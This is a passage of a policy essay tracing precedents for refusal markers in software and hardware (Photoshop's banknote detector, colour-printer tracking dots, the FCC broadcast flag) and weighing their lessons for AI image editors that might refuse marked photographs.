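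The timing gave another clue. Whole banknotes quickly produced the error message, and ordinary pictures quickly opened, but borderline pictures took a few seconds longer. Murdoch guessed that the detector runs a series of tests and adds up their scores. If $S_k$ is the total after test $k$, the rule would be

$$S_k \ge U_k:\ \text{refuse} \qquad S_k \le L_k:\ \text{open} \qquad L_k < S_k < U_k:\ \text{run test } k+1$$

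where $U_k$ and $L_k$ are upper and lower limits. With a design like this, the slow and more accurate tests run only on doubtful pictures, so most customers never notice a delay.

False refusals seem to have been very rare. Murdoch tried and failed to make the detector reject something that wasn't a banknote, and concluded that its designers preferred to miss some banknotes. That suited Adobe, which said it had turned down earlier versions because they rejected too many innocent pictures. Missing a banknote does a software company almost no harm compared with losing a customer's goodwill by blocking a holiday photograph. The central banks needed Adobe's consent, so they had to improve the detector. An AI developer would presumably also insist on few false refusals, and GuardDoor's autoencoder trace would probably fail that test because it also turns up on innocent pictures.

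The detector also missed notes it was never meant to recognise. A test from the magazine Network World, reprinted in The E-Sylum's *Anti-Counterfeiting Software* (2004), found that Photoshop CS recognised the new $20 bill, the €10 and €20 notes, several Canadian notes and the English £20. It let through the old $20 bill and the $1, $10, $50 and $100 bills of the time.

Central banks can close that gap by waiting, because banknotes wear out. The European Central Bank's article *Euro banknotes* (2004) reports that 2,663 million euro notes were found unfit for use in 2003, about a third of the average number in circulation. A newly marked design can therefore replace an unmarked one within a few years. No similar process removes the unmarked photographs already posted online.

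### Why the companies agreed

The central banks made it easy for companies to agree by supplying the detector free, as finished code that a company could add to its product without doing any research. Murdoch and Laurie note that the code was closed even to the companies that installed it. When Route Fifty asked how many companies used it, a US Federal Reserve spokeswoman declined to say, citing confidentiality agreements (*Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters*). A company could therefore join without telling its customers that the product would refuse some of their requests.

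Adobe gave its reasons in a statement that a user copied into the DPReview forum thread *Photoshop CS Adds Banknote Image Detection, Blocking*. Adobe called counterfeiting "a special case", in which its own technology was making a crime easier and the requested remedy would have little effect on honest customers. It added that central banks would have no reason to restrict anything other than banknotes. Connor told CBS News that the average consumer would never encounter the detector in daily use.

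Competition was not much of an obstacle either. In Alberts (2004), *Adobe clarifies counterfeit deterrence stance*, Adobe pointed out that other software and hardware makers had included the same or similar technology, and that most colour copiers already would not copy modern currency. A customer who switched from Photoshop to Paint Shop Pro might have met the same message.

The request to manufacturers came with some pressure. The CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes adoption as voluntary, but also mentions that a number of countries are considering legislation, import restrictions and preferences in government purchasing. A manufacturer reading that might well decide to install the free version now. It is hard to know how much this mattered, because the companies publicly gave crime prevention as their reason.

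Most of these reasons are weaker for photographs. Almost everyone agrees that people shouldn't print their own money, and the institutions asking for the refusal are the ones that issue the notes. A photograph's owner has no comparable standing with Adobe, and many edits of other people's photographs are legal. False refusals would also be much more common, because few customers open a banknote in Photoshop in a given year, but editing pictures of people is a large part of what image editors are for.

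Because the detector was kept secret, customers first heard of it when it blocked somebody's picture. According to Associated Press' *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures* (2004), the security expert Bruce Schneier praised the technology, but Gene Spafford of Purdue University said Adobe should have prominently told its customers about it. He also wondered how closely Adobe had been able to examine code it hadn't written, and what else the code might be doing. The central banks addressed this sort of worry in their March announcement, saying that the detector could not track anyone's use of a computer. Their later FAQ says that independent testers confirmed that it does not affect privacy.

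### Europe's plan to make detection compulsory

The European Central Bank (ECB) wanted to go further, and in late 2003 it consulted the public on a possible EU law that would require counterfeit deterrence technology. The very broad wording, which Murdoch and Laurie quote, covered any equipment or software, made or sold in the EU, that could capture, transfer or manipulate digital images for the purposes of counterfeiting.

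Murdoch and Laurie asked what that would include. Their examples were GIMP, a free image editor; Perl, a programming language; the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system; and GCC, a program that turns source code into working software. The last three aren't image editors, but a counterfeiter could use any of them to build or run one.

In June 2004 the Observer reported that legislators would draft the planned law by the end of the year. In August the ECB repeated that it wanted EU-wide legislation requiring manufacturers and importers of PC hardware and software to include the central banks' modules. The passage on counterfeit deterrence in the ECB's *Annual Report 2004* (2005), published the following spring, covers cooperation with the police, training for people who handle cash and the testing of new equipment, but does not mention the proposed law.

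It is unclear when or why the ECB gave up the idea. The EU passed a directive on counterfeiting in 2014, but EU Monitor's *Directive 2014/62* describes a law about criminal offences and penalties. By November 2025 the ECB was describing the Counterfeit Deterrence System simply as a technology that the central banks' group "supports and uses". The breadth of the original proposal may have been part of the problem, since legislators would have had to decide which general-purpose software it covered. Perhaps enough companies had also adopted the technology voluntarily that the central banks lost interest in compelling the rest.

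### Blocked designers and easy cracks

Within days of the story breaking, a British designer named Jason Sheldon complained that Photoshop CS wouldn't let him reproduce banknotes, even though the Bank of England had given him written permission to do so for clients or for his own art (The Register, *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users*, 2004). The software had no way to check for such permission.

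In many countries, the law depends on what people do with a picture of a banknote. The Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes*, for instance, requires lawful reproductions to be single-sided and at least 25% larger or smaller than the real note. Someone making an oversized note for a poster could meet both conditions and still be unable to open the scan, because the detector acts before the program has any information about what the user intends to print.

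In countries where the detector restricts copying, the central banks promised that they or another authority would make banknote images available for lawful use, and the website in the error message directs people to those images. This is a workable way to handle exceptions when a few dozen institutions issue all the marked items. A marking service for private photographs would need a way to handle exceptions for millions of owners, many of whom nobody could reach.

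Bypassing the detector was easier than asking permission. The technology magazine Wired reported in mid-January 2004 that the detector was easy to defeat, and Murdoch expected that someone could bypass it without understanding how it recognised banknotes. In *Defending cash* (2008), a blogger at the payments consultancy Consult Hyperion described scanning a £5 note, getting the error message and taking two minutes to find a downloadable crack that switched off the check in Photoshop. He doubted that the check helped much.

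Murdoch and Laurie note that a check's being easy to remove may not matter if the aim is only to prevent casual counterfeiting. The CBCDG describes its system as one layer of protection among several. A person who gets past Photoshop's check may still have a printer that blocks the job. Any fake they do print lacks a genuine note's paper, raised ink and hologram, so a cashier may well reject it. According to the ECB's 2004 article, people could readily tell the vast majority of counterfeits from genuine notes by feeling, looking at and tilting them.

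The stranger with the wedding photograph faces none of these later checks, because he doesn't need to print the handcuffs picture or pass it to a trained cashier. Once an image editor has produced it, he can post it, and most people who see it have no original to compare it with. A detector for photographs would therefore have to prevent more of the misuse by itself than Photoshop's banknote detector did.

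### GIMP and the sealed component

Murdoch and Laurie concluded that free software under the GNU General Public License (GPL), such as GIMP, could not include the central banks' detector. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a program to make its source code available too, and the central banks kept the detector's source code secret.

Publishing the detector's source code would solve the licence problem, but a counterfeiter could then read the code and delete it. The American journalist Declan McCullagh made a similar point when he sent the Observer's story to his mailing list. McCullagh (2004), *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature*, describes a hypothetical version of GIMP with a currency detector that users could turn off when they built the program. He thought the European plan assumed that people can't modify their own software and that its maker is subject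 to European law. Neither assumption tends to hold for free software, whose contributors may live anywhere.

GIMP, a free program that does many of the same things as Photoshop, is not publicly known to have adopted the system. Someone blocked by Photoshop has therefore long been able to switch to GIMP without cracking any software. This doesn't seem to have made the central banks abandon the scheme. They also had their detector in printers and scanners, which are much harder for customers to modify than software, and a counterfeiter needs a printer whichever editor he uses.

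An AI editor running on someone's own computer has no such second place to build in a refusal. A user who gets past the model's refusal, or chooses another model, doesn't necessarily need any other machine that could block the misuse of a photograph.

### Whether it reduced counterfeiting

The scheme has lasted. The CBCDG had 27 members in 2004 and now has 36 central banks and note printing authorities, including the US Federal Reserve, the Bank of Japan and the ECB. China and India are not on its list of countries, although both print five-ring patterns of their own on some notes. Digimarc's contract with the group runs to the end of 2029. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* still says that Photoshop will not open detailed images of banknotes, and that Adobe included the detector at the central banks' request.

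It is much harder to say whether the detector has prevented any counterfeiting. The figures for the euro, which cover only the fakes that somebody found, look like this:

| Period | Counterfeit euro notes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2003 | 311,000 | ECB |
| January–June 2004 | 307,000 | ECB |
| All of 2004 | 594,000 | ECB |
| January–June 2010 | 387,000 | UK government |

The total for 2004 was 7.8% higher than for 2003, but the increase had been far steeper the year before. According to the ECB's annual report, the levelling-off began in the last quarter of 2003, when Photoshop CS appeared, but this timing is only weak evidence that the software had an effect. Adobe said that it was not the first software company to include the detector, so the scheme began before Photoshop CS was released. Euro banknotes were also less than two years old. Counterfeits of a new banknote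 start at zero and increase as criminals learn to make them, and that growth has to slow at some point.

The 2010 figure is higher than the one for early 2004, even though many more people must have owned software or printers with the detector by then. The increase doesn't show that the detector failed, because there were also more genuine notes to copy. Counterfeits were rare throughout. In 2004, an average of 8.9 billion genuine notes were in circulation, and people found about 67 fakes for every million of them.

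Over the following years, the ECB also introduced a second series of euro notes with better security features (from 2013), police forces cooperated more closely, and many people began paying by card. The detector's effect therefore cannot be isolated from totals like these. A better test would count only fakes made with ordinary scanners and printers, and compare banknotes that carried the watermark with similar ones that did not yet. The $20 and $10 bills of early 2004 would have made a decent pair, because Photoshop recognised the new version of one and not the other. The central banks may have such figures, but their published totals don't break counterfeits down this way.

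The scheme's long survival is some evidence that its members think it worthwhile, as is their renewal of Digimarc's contract two years early. But leaving a working detector in place costs software companies little, and a cheap precaution can last for decades without anyone finding out how effective it is. The scheme's survival is therefore better evidence that companies will tolerate a marker than that the marker works.

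### AI image generators and banknotes

Counterfeiters now have AI tools too, and central banks know it. In the *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 7 November 2025* (2025), the bank welcomed that a proposed EU programme against counterfeiting takes threats from artificial intelligence into account. It describes the Counterfeit Deterrence System separately, as a response to digital imaging hardware and software in general.

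It is unclear whether any AI image generator includes the central banks' detector. Adobe would be an obvious candidate because Photoshop already has the detector, but Adobe's help page covers only opening banknote images and doesn't mention the program's AI features. Testing a generator would not settle the question either, because a company's ordinary safety filters can block requests for a $20 bill under its own rules, and users might not be able to tell that refusal from one triggered by a watermark.

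The detector would also suit AI tools that edit uploaded images better than those that generate images from text. An uploaded scan of a banknote contains the watermark, so the developer could check for it much as Photoshop does. If the customer only types a description, there is no marked original to check. The model would draw a banknote from what it learned in training, and it might reproduce the portrait and the large numerals without the fine detail that carries the watermark. To stop that, a developer would need a filter that recognises what banknotes look like, which is content moderation and doesn't depend on a marker.

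## Tracking dots in colour laser printers

Most colour laser printers and copiers add a faint grid of yellow dots to every colour page. The grid encodes the machine's serial number and often the date and time of printing. Xerox and Canon developed such codes in the mid-1980s to calm fears that people would use colour copiers to counterfeit money. The central banks behind Photoshop's banknote detector also helped police forces use the codes.

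The dots don't block copying. A copier with no separate banknote detector will copy a $20 bill and add the dots to the copy, which the police can then use to try to trace the machine. The dots show that manufacturers will quietly build in a feature that governments want, and that the public may not learn of it for a long time, in this case about twenty years, until October 2004. But because the dots don't stop customers from copying anything, they aren't evidence of whether a company would turn away its own customers to protect somebody else.

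### One page from a copy shop

In 2005 EFF, the digital rights group, printed test sheets at copy shops in San Francisco and examined them under a cheap computer microscope. It published the dots from one sheet, printed on a Xerox DocuColor 12 at a FedEx Kinko's, before it knew how to read them. Later that year, EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explained how to read most of them.

The grid has 15 columns and 8 rows, fits within half an inch by an inch, and repeats across the page. The top row and the leftmost column are only for checking. The printer adds dots there so that every column, and every row below the top one, has an odd number of dots. If someone misreads a single dot, one row and one column will have an even number of dots, and the mistake is where they cross. All the counts are odd on the Sacramento Street sheet, so EFF probably transcribed it correctly.

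The other seven rows are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and each column stands for the number

$$v = \sum_{k=0}^{6} d_k\,2^k$$

where $d_k$ is 1 if there is a dot in the row worth $2^k$ and 0 if there isn't. In the sixth column, for example, there are dots in the rows worth 16, 4 and 1, so the column stands for 21.

| Columns | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 14, 13, 12, 11 | 21, 05, 28, 57 | Serial number 21052857 |
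| 8, 7, 6 | 5, 6, 21 | 21 June 2005 |
| 5, 2 | 12, 50 | 12:50 |

The serial number follows directly from the guide. *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (Schoen, 2007), a talk by the EFF technologist who led the project, lists one number each for the year, month, day, hour and minute. The date is an inference from that list, and a fairly safe one, because the values give a Tuesday lunchtime in the summer when EFF was doing this work.

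The serial number of a copy shop's printer identifies only the shop. If the dots also record when the page was printed, an investigator could ask who was using the machine at that time.

The code was fairly easy to break. According to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*, the team printed the same page repeatedly and noticed that the right-hand side of the grid stayed the same while other parts changed in small steps. Musgrove (2005), in *Sleuths Crack Tracking Code Discovered in Color Printers*, reported that EFF spent months collecting samples and then gave them to an intern, who worked out the code in about a week.

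### Voluntary, with a law in prospect

No known law made manufacturers add the dots. *IDs in Color Copies* (Weinstein, 1999) describes their motives, based on a long conversation with one of Xerox's anti-counterfeiting experts. Colour copiers first appeared in Japan, and the manufacturers there worried that governments would restrict the machines, so they began adding identification codes to head off legislation. At least one American manufacturer started with a serial number etched into the underside of the copying glass. In 1999 American law still did not require the codes, but manufacturers had the clear impression that Congress would pass such a law if they stopped adding them.

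Government files support this account. EFF asked ten federal agencies for records on the dots, and in December 2008 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints American banknotes, released some. The most useful is a July 1995 letter from the chairman of the central banks' study group on copiers to Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. According to a summary attached to EFF's copy, the Japanese manufacturers' association had "voluntarily developed" a tracing system that was already in operation. At the time, the association's members made all the world's colour copiers.

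The same letter shows that refusals were taking longer. The central banks wanted copiers to recognise banknotes in two ways, by a printed mark and by special fibres in the paper. The manufacturers accepted the printed mark, and the central banks expected new copiers to be able to detect it from August 1996. But the manufacturers resisted the fibres because they had no experience with the microwave detector needed to read them. They were still willing to build in refusals as well as tracing. *Agenda/Summary for Plenary Meeting* (Stone, 1998) reported that all the major manufacturers were by then installing detectors for the printed mark. But tracing was easier to add, since it needed no change to the banknotes and could never stop a customer's job by mistake.

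The study group's steering committee also thought that a law might eventually be necessary to keep out imported copiers and scanners without adequate anti-counterfeiting systems, and appointed a few experts to look into it. Ferguson (1995), in *ACD Steering Committee Meeting*, recorded that the group had approved both a "finger print" and a "shut down pattern", and had proposed that each country consider requiring them in copiers. Manufacturers who volunteered were probably choosing the terms for something they expected to have to do anyway.

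According to minutes from June 1998 in EFF's files, the manufacturers' association had also paid the whole cost of the tracing system until then, and was now asking for 500,000 yen (a few thousand dollars) towards a software upgrade. Delegates were also reminded to report any trouble getting information from individual manufacturers, so perhaps not all manufacturers were equally helpful.

*Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on these files and on EU documents, describes how the tracing worked. Each year the manufacturers sent lists of their codes to the association. The association produced a program called BITMAP, and in 1998 it was still sending it out on floppy disks to some 23 countries. An investigator scanned the counterfeit, BITMAP identified the manufacturer, and a designated employee there looked up the machine.

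It is less clear whether every manufacturer took part. In a 2015 note in its *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots*, EFF wrote that some of the files "suggested" a secret agreement between governments and all the major makers of colour laser printers, but that it still didn't know whether this was correct. EFF found yellow dots on pages from nearly all the Canon machines it tested, but not from any of the 14 Oki or four Samsung models. A "no" on the list means only that nobody saw yellow dots, so those printers may have used some other code.

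The codes may have spread so widely partly because few companies make print engines. EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* points out that a handful of companies supply the engines for printers sold under many brand names. Schoen noticed that Dell's code was Xerox's rotated 90 degrees, and suggested that the engine suppliers, rather than the printer brands, might be designing the codes. Similarly, many image apps send their requests to a few companies' models, so a refusal built into one of those models would reach customers of apps whose makers had never heard of the marker.

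### In print for years before anyone noticed

The dots were never completely secret. In April 1993 the magazine Popular Science reported that each Canon colour copier embedded an invisible code in its copies. A special scanner and a computer program could recover the copier's serial number from the code, and so identify the registered buyer. In *Future Copy*, someone signing as a2 (1993) sent the item to a mailing list with a warning for whistleblowers. Weinstein found that the codes were well known in the trade and had appeared in the Wall Street Journal, though many outsiders thought they were an urban legend. In *Class Characteristics of Counterfeit Protection System Codes of Color Laser Copiers*, Tweedy (2001) told forensic examiners how to use the codes. Xerox mentioned a marking system in the German documentation for one of its machines.

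The public learned of the codes in October 2004, when newspapers reported that railway police in the Netherlands had used them to investigate forged train tickets. A month later, PC World reported that the practice was also common in the United States. The public had been unaware of the codes for about twenty years, although people could have learned of them from a magazine after less than ten.

Secrecy may also have made the codes less useful, because a code can only deter people who have heard of it. At best, it can help to catch the rest. Weinstein passed on a Secret Service estimate that attempts to counterfeit money on colour copiers had fallen by about 30% since word of the manufacturers' measures spread through the industry. The figure is second-hand, and the measures included copiers that poured extra blue-green toner over anything resembling money, so nobody can tell how much the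 codes contributed.

### Train tickets and a leaked document

In 2005 a Secret Service spokesman told Musgrove that the codes were "strictly a countermeasure" against counterfeiting. Xerox had told EFF that it identified machines only in cases of suspected counterfeit money. But the Dutch police had already used the codes to investigate train tickets. *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers* (Canton, 2008) reports that in that case the distributor could match the serial number only to a batch, so the officers left with the sales details of about 100 printers. By 2007, according to *Tracking dots in printers*, Europol was handling more tracing requests about documents than about forged euros.

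The best-known case involves a leak rather than forgery. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a secret document from the US National Security Agency, and the authorities arrested Reality Winner, a contractor, for leaking it. Outsiders who examined the published pages found yellow dots. According to *Why do printers add secret tracking dots?*, the dots seemed to encode a serial number and a printing time of 06:20 on 9 May 2017. Winner later agreed to a plea deal with a sentence of at least five years.

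It isn't clear that the dots led investigators to the leaker, though people often tell the story that way. Sophos News (2018) wrote only that they "may have been one of many clues". The outsiders showed that the published pages contained a time and a serial number, but they didn't show that investigators had used them. An agency that records its employees' print jobs can find out who printed a document without the dots. The case does show that a newspaper can expose a source by publishing a scan without knowing that it contains tracking dots.

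### The Dresden study

A year later, researchers at the Technical University in Dresden made the codes much easier to study and defeat. *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. Sophos News reported that the researchers found four formats, which is few for so many manufacturers and fits Schoen's idea about shared parts.

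They also released free software that can read the codes and make printed pages anonymous. In a statement from TU Dresden (2018), Escher argued that citizens should know about the codes and the surveillance they make possible. Richter, who wrote the software for his master's thesis, said that freedom of speech should include exposing wrongdoing in companies and government bodies.

Printers are hard to modify, and Schoen had warned in 2007 that reverse engineering would be much harder if the code was in specialised hardware. The Dresden software avoids this problem because it runs on the user's computer and doesn't modify the printer. As with Photoshop's banknote check, one skilled person's work became a download that anyone could use, but this one took much longer to appear, presumably because the dots weren't stopping anyone from printing.

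### What secrecy cost in trust

The manufacturers' silence made the tracking dots look worse than they might have otherwise. Dutch members of parliament demanded a list of the companies involved and an explanation of the secrecy. In Pinsent Masons' *Secret tracking codes in laser printers cracked*, EFF lawyer Lee Tien asked what other deals companies had made with governments. Schoen mentions a person who asked how to turn off the tracking and then received a visit from the Secret Service. Thousands of people later asked manufacturers the same question in protest. According to Canton, EU justice commissioner Franco Frattini told the European Parliament that such tracking might violate the right to privacy.

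Outsiders also had no way to check what the companies told them. In 1999, Xerox's expert told Weinstein that the company had dropped dates and times from its codes, at least for the time being, because customers often set the clocks wrongly. The Sacramento Street sheet from 2005 has both a date and a time. Xerox may have started including them again, or the expert may have been wrong about that model, but customers would not have learned about it in either case.

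The most lasting harm has been to the whole industry. EFF now advises people to assume that all recent colour laser printers add some kind of tracking code, including those it lists as having no visible dots. It has offered to publish a statement from any manufacturer that disputes this, but even a company that never added a code would find that hard to prove. It is less clear that any manufacturer lost sales, because customers who objected had few other printers to choose from.

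### Whether an AI developer could do the same

People noticed Photoshop's banknote detector within months because it interrupted their work, whereas the printer dots never did. They would notice a refusal in an AI editor for the same reason, and probably sooner, because so many people use these tools and compare results online.

The cause of a refusal triggered by a marker might stay hidden for longer than the dots did, because users could easily mistake it for an ordinary safety refusal. Researchers could find the marker by submitting marked and unmarked copies of the same photograph, but they would first have to suspect that it existed. The dots had been on people's printouts for years before EFF read them, which took only a week once it had the samples.

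A tracing feature would be easier to keep secret in an AI model than in a printer. Anyone with a blue torch can see the yellow dots, but a developer can design a watermark that only its own software detects. The developer of a closed model may not need a watermark, because its servers can record which account requested each picture. An employee could still leak the arrangement, but the dots didn't become widely known just because hundreds of people in the printer business, the police and the central banks knew about them.

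Photographs are different because their owners have to ask for the marker. The woman in the wedding photograph can't do that if she has never heard of it, so a developer that wanted to protect her would have to announce the scheme. It could keep secret only how the detector works, as the central banks did with theirs.

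## The broadcast flag for American digital television

No known law required manufacturers to add banknote detectors or tracking dots. But in November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, ordered manufacturers to make digital television receivers that detected a marker called the broadcast flag. The receivers had to restrict what viewers could do with any programme that carried the flag. A court struck down the order eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply.

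### One label in an open signal

American stations broadcast digital television unencrypted, so anyone with an aerial and a suitable tuner could watch it. A viewer could also record a perfect digital copy and put it on the internet, which the film studios wanted to prevent.

A digital broadcast contains tables of information about each programme as well as the sound and pictures. The entries are called descriptors, and according to *HDTV & Broadcast Flags* each has a length, a block of data and a tag that identifies its type. The broadcast flag is a descriptor whose tag stands for redistribution control, and a programme is flagged if it includes this descriptor. The format has room for further instructions, but the FCC didn't let stations send any, so the flag could only be present or absent.

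The flag doesn't scramble the broadcast, so a receiver that doesn't check for it gets the same picture as one that does. As TV Tech's *Retransmission control* points out, the standard that defines the flag doesn't specify how a receiver should respond, so a station could follow the standard perfectly without any effect.

A manufacturer had little reason to honour the flag if its competitors did not. Its televisions would do less than theirs, and anyone who wanted to put programmes online would buy theirs instead. In *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003), the order that set up the scheme, the FCC accepted that the flag, a one-bit label, could work only if all receivers responded to it. The rule therefore covered every new television, recorder and computer tuner card that could receive digital broadcasts.

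### Studios, broadcasters and their opponents

The plan came from industry. Between November 2001 and June 2002, more than 80 representatives of electronics, computing, film, cable and broadcasting companies discussed it. They agreed on how to signal that a programme was protected, but not on who would approve the technologies for protecting it or how far a home network extended.

The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the film studios' trade body, then sent the FCC draft rules it had written with a group of electronics companies that had their own copy-protection system to license. Studios and broadcasters argued that without protection the best programmes would move from free television to pay channels. The National Football League also wanted a flag, and warned that free copies online could reduce sales abroad.

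Opponents thought the danger was exaggerated. One estimated that uploading an hour of high-definition television over an ordinary home connection could take four days. EFF said the television programmes already online came from analogue broadcasts and cable. Libraries worried that the flag would interfere with teaching, and the American Foundation for the Blind worried that it would hinder people who take equipment apart to make it accessible. The electronics manufacturers' association said it wouldn't object as long as people could still make copies.

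The FCC conceded that widespread copying of high-definition broadcasts was "not imminent", but wanted to act early because the receivers people already owned had no flag detector and would keep working for years. In 2003 there were few enough of these receivers for the studios to tolerate, but the agency thought that would change as sales grew. Developers of open-weight models would face a similar problem with the copies people have already downloaded.

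The FCC also considered two stronger methods. It decided against encrypting broadcasts because existing televisions would have needed extra equipment to keep working, which it thought too great a burden on their owners. Digimarc, the company behind the banknote watermark, and others proposed watermarking the programmes because a watermark, unlike a flag, can survive conversion to an analogue signal, but the FCC judged that watermarking wasn't ready.

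Stations could flag any programme. Manufacturers and consumer groups had asked the FCC to forbid flags on news and public-interest programmes, but it didn't want to decide which programmes deserved protection. Two commissioners dissented in part because a station could flag material that was already in the public domain. That differs from the case of the woman with the wedding photograph, who would be marking her own picture.

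### What a receiver had to do by July 2005

The FCC said repeatedly that viewers could go on recording programmes and copying them for personal use. It wanted to stop only "indiscriminate redistribution", mainly over the internet. The detailed rules, which the FCC published that December under the same title as the order, therefore listed where a receiver could send a flagged programme:

| Destination | Condition |
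|---|---|
| Analogue output | None |
| Signal in a standard digital television format | The flag had to stay in it |
| Digital output | An approved technology had to protect it |
| Unprotected computer display output (DVI) | No more than 350,000 pixels per frame |
| Digital recording | Playable only through the device that made it, or made by an approved method |

The limit for computer displays was about 720 by 480 pixels, roughly a sixth of a full high-definition frame. Receivers also had to treat programmes they hadn't checked for the flag much like flagged ones, so a manufacturer couldn't escape the restrictions by leaving out the detector.

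These were the compliance rules. A second set, the robustness rules, specified how hard it had to be for a receiver's owner to bypass them. Both sets applied to products made from 1 July 2005.

Manufacturers first needed to know which protection technologies they could use. Under one of the options in the MPAA's draft, a technology would have qualified if three major studios or broadcasting groups used or approved it. The FCC was uneasy about giving one industry so much control and decided to judge the technologies itself. Its *Digital Output Protection Technology and Recording Method Certifications* (2004) approved all thirteen technologies submitted, subject to some conditions. They included Microsoft's Windows Media Digital Rights Management, TiVo's TiVoGuard, the HDCP system for display connections, four versions of MagicGate for recordings, and a protected form of the D-VHS videotape.

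Another of the thirteen, Digital Transmission Content Protection (DTCP), came from Hitachi, Intel, Matsushita, Sony and Toshiba. A DTCP device encrypts programmes and sends them only to devices that have proved they also use DTCP. One source can supply up to 34 devices. To keep programmes within a home, the companies' licensing body promised that data could pass through no more than three routers, and that a message and its reply could take no longer than seven milliseconds. If someone steals or copies a device's secret key, the licensing body can blacklist that device. Other devices receive the blacklist along with programmes and from new equipment, and then refuse to exchange programmes with the blacklisted device.

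The rules were elaborate for a yes-or-no label, and they affected people who had nothing to do with piracy. TV Tech's *The Impact of the FCC's Broadcast Flag on Demodulation* warned that some professional receivers seemed to break the new rules because they had a type of unprotected digital output that studios use.

Manufacturers don't seem to have considered the flag detector expensive. Thomson and Zenith told the FCC that the cost would be very small, at least for products that could use existing protection technologies. Thomson planned to include the detector a year early, and Zenith and Mitsubishi said they would try to. All three companies wrote in October 2003, shortly before the FCC adopted the order, when they could probably expect a rule that would also bind their competitors.

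### Locks for ordinary users

The MPAA and its partners wanted receivers that could withstand attacks by experts. The FCC thought that excessive for what the MPAA itself called a "speed bump", and required only that the protection could not be defeated "merely by an ordinary user using generally-available tools or equipment". Those tools included screwdrivers, soldering irons, and the debuggers and decompilers that programmers use to examine software. They did not include products made specifically to defeat the protection.

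The FCC cited DVDs to show that weak copy protection could be good enough. Programs that broke DVD encryption were available online, yet the studios had earned a record $11.6 billion from DVD sales and rentals in 2002. This is decent evidence that studios can do well with imperfect protection, but it doesn't show how much copying the encryption prevented, because DVDs might have sold just as well without it.

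The MPAA argued that a person who hacks a receiver disables the protection on that one device and nowhere else. But if that person puts the recording online, everyone else can download it with their own receivers' protection intact. Suppose $n$ people receive a programme, and each independently has a small probability $p$ of both defeating the protection and uploading the result. The probability that at least one unprotected copy gets out is

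$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a million viewers and $p$ at one in 100,000, the chance that at least one viewer hacks the flag is more than 99.99%. The numbers are invented, but a popular programme has so many viewers that even very rare hacking would be enough. The flag might still have reduced casual sharing of less popular programmes.

Refusals in image editors have an advantage over the broadcast flag in this respect. A stranger who gets a photograph past an editor's detector can abuse only that photograph, and anyone who wants to abuse another has to get past the detector again. This advantage shrinks if someone publishes a program that removes the markers.

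There were also legal ways round the flag. The EFF's *FNPRM Comments* (2004) to the FCC listed three: analogue outputs, which could carry unprotected high-resolution pictures; receivers sold before July 2005, including cheap tuner cards for computers; and the lower-resolution DVI output. The FCC knew about these gaps but thought a speed bump was still worth having.

The MPAA also worried about forged flags. Someone could add a flag to the contents of a DVD, and a recorder might then treat the film as a broadcast. This would have made the film easier to copy, because the flag allowed personal copying and the DVD's own protection didn't. The FCC declined to regulate the equipment for adding flags, since the danger was to DVDs and pay television rather than broadcasts.

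### GNU Radio and software that users can change

In an ordinary digital television, a chip turns the incoming radio signal into a stream of data, a step called demodulation. GNU Radio, a free program written by volunteers in several countries, does this in software. A converter measures the signal at very short intervals and sends these measurements to a general-purpose computer, where the program turns them into data. By early 2004, GNU Radio could demodulate American digital television.

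It wasn't clear whether the rules covered GNU Radio. The FCC had defined a demodulator as a "component, or set of components" designed to demodulate television. EFF argued that a program isn't a component and that an ordinary computer isn't designed for that purpose. It also noted that the FCC had left out the MPAA draft's explicit mention of software. But the FCC had asked for further comments on how the flag should affect open-source receivers, so it might still have extended the rules to them.

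EFF warned that this would make GNU Radio unlawful. The robustness rule required protection that ordinary users couldn't defeat, and GNU Radio's ordinary users often changed the program. Its programmers could easily have added a flag detector, but they published the source code so that users could modify it, and most users compiled the program themselves and could have deleted the detector first. GIMP lacked the central banks' detector because that detector was secret, but GNU Radio's openness would have been a problem with any detector.

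EFF also objected on free-speech grounds. American courts treat software that people publish to express ideas as protected speech, so the government would have had to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. According to EFF, the flag's supporters hadn't documented any case of someone sharing a digital television broadcast online.

Even if the FCC had left GNU Radio alone, the rules would have caused problems for more conventional open-source programs. Many people watched television on a computer with a tuner card, which demodulates the signal in hardware and passes the result to a program. From July 2005, a new card could have passed a broadcast that was flagged, or that hadn't been checked for the flag, only to software that kept it protected from the computer's owner. An open-source viewing program would have had trouble qualifying because its users could rewrite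 it.

A similar law for AI could be much harsher on open-weight models than it would first appear. If developers had to build in refusals that ordinary users couldn't remove with widely available tools, they might not be able to publish weights at all, because fine-tuning software is widely available and can remove refusals.

### The court's reasoning

Nine library and consumer organizations asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to overturn the order. Public Knowledge, one of the nine, lists EFF, Consumers Union and the American Library Association among the others. The court ruled for them on 6 May 2005 in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al*.

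The organizations first had to show that the rule would harm at least one of their members. The court accepted the example of the libraries at North Carolina State University, which helped a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show online for a distance-learning course. Students needed a password to watch the clips, and the FCC didn't dispute that this was lawful. The flag would probably have prevented it, so the case depended partly on a false refusal. The MPAA replied that any harm would come from manufacturers who hadn't yet designed suitable devices. The judges called this argument "specious", because the rule would probably stop the libraries from sharing clips they could otherwise share.

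The court then considered whether the FCC had the power to make such a rule. An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and no statute mentioned anything like the flag. The FCC relied on its "ancillary" authority, a general power to make rules that help it carry out its other duties. Under earlier cases, it could use this power only if the subject of the rule fell within its general jurisdiction, which covers communication by wire or radio, and the rule was reasonably connected to a duty Congress had given it.

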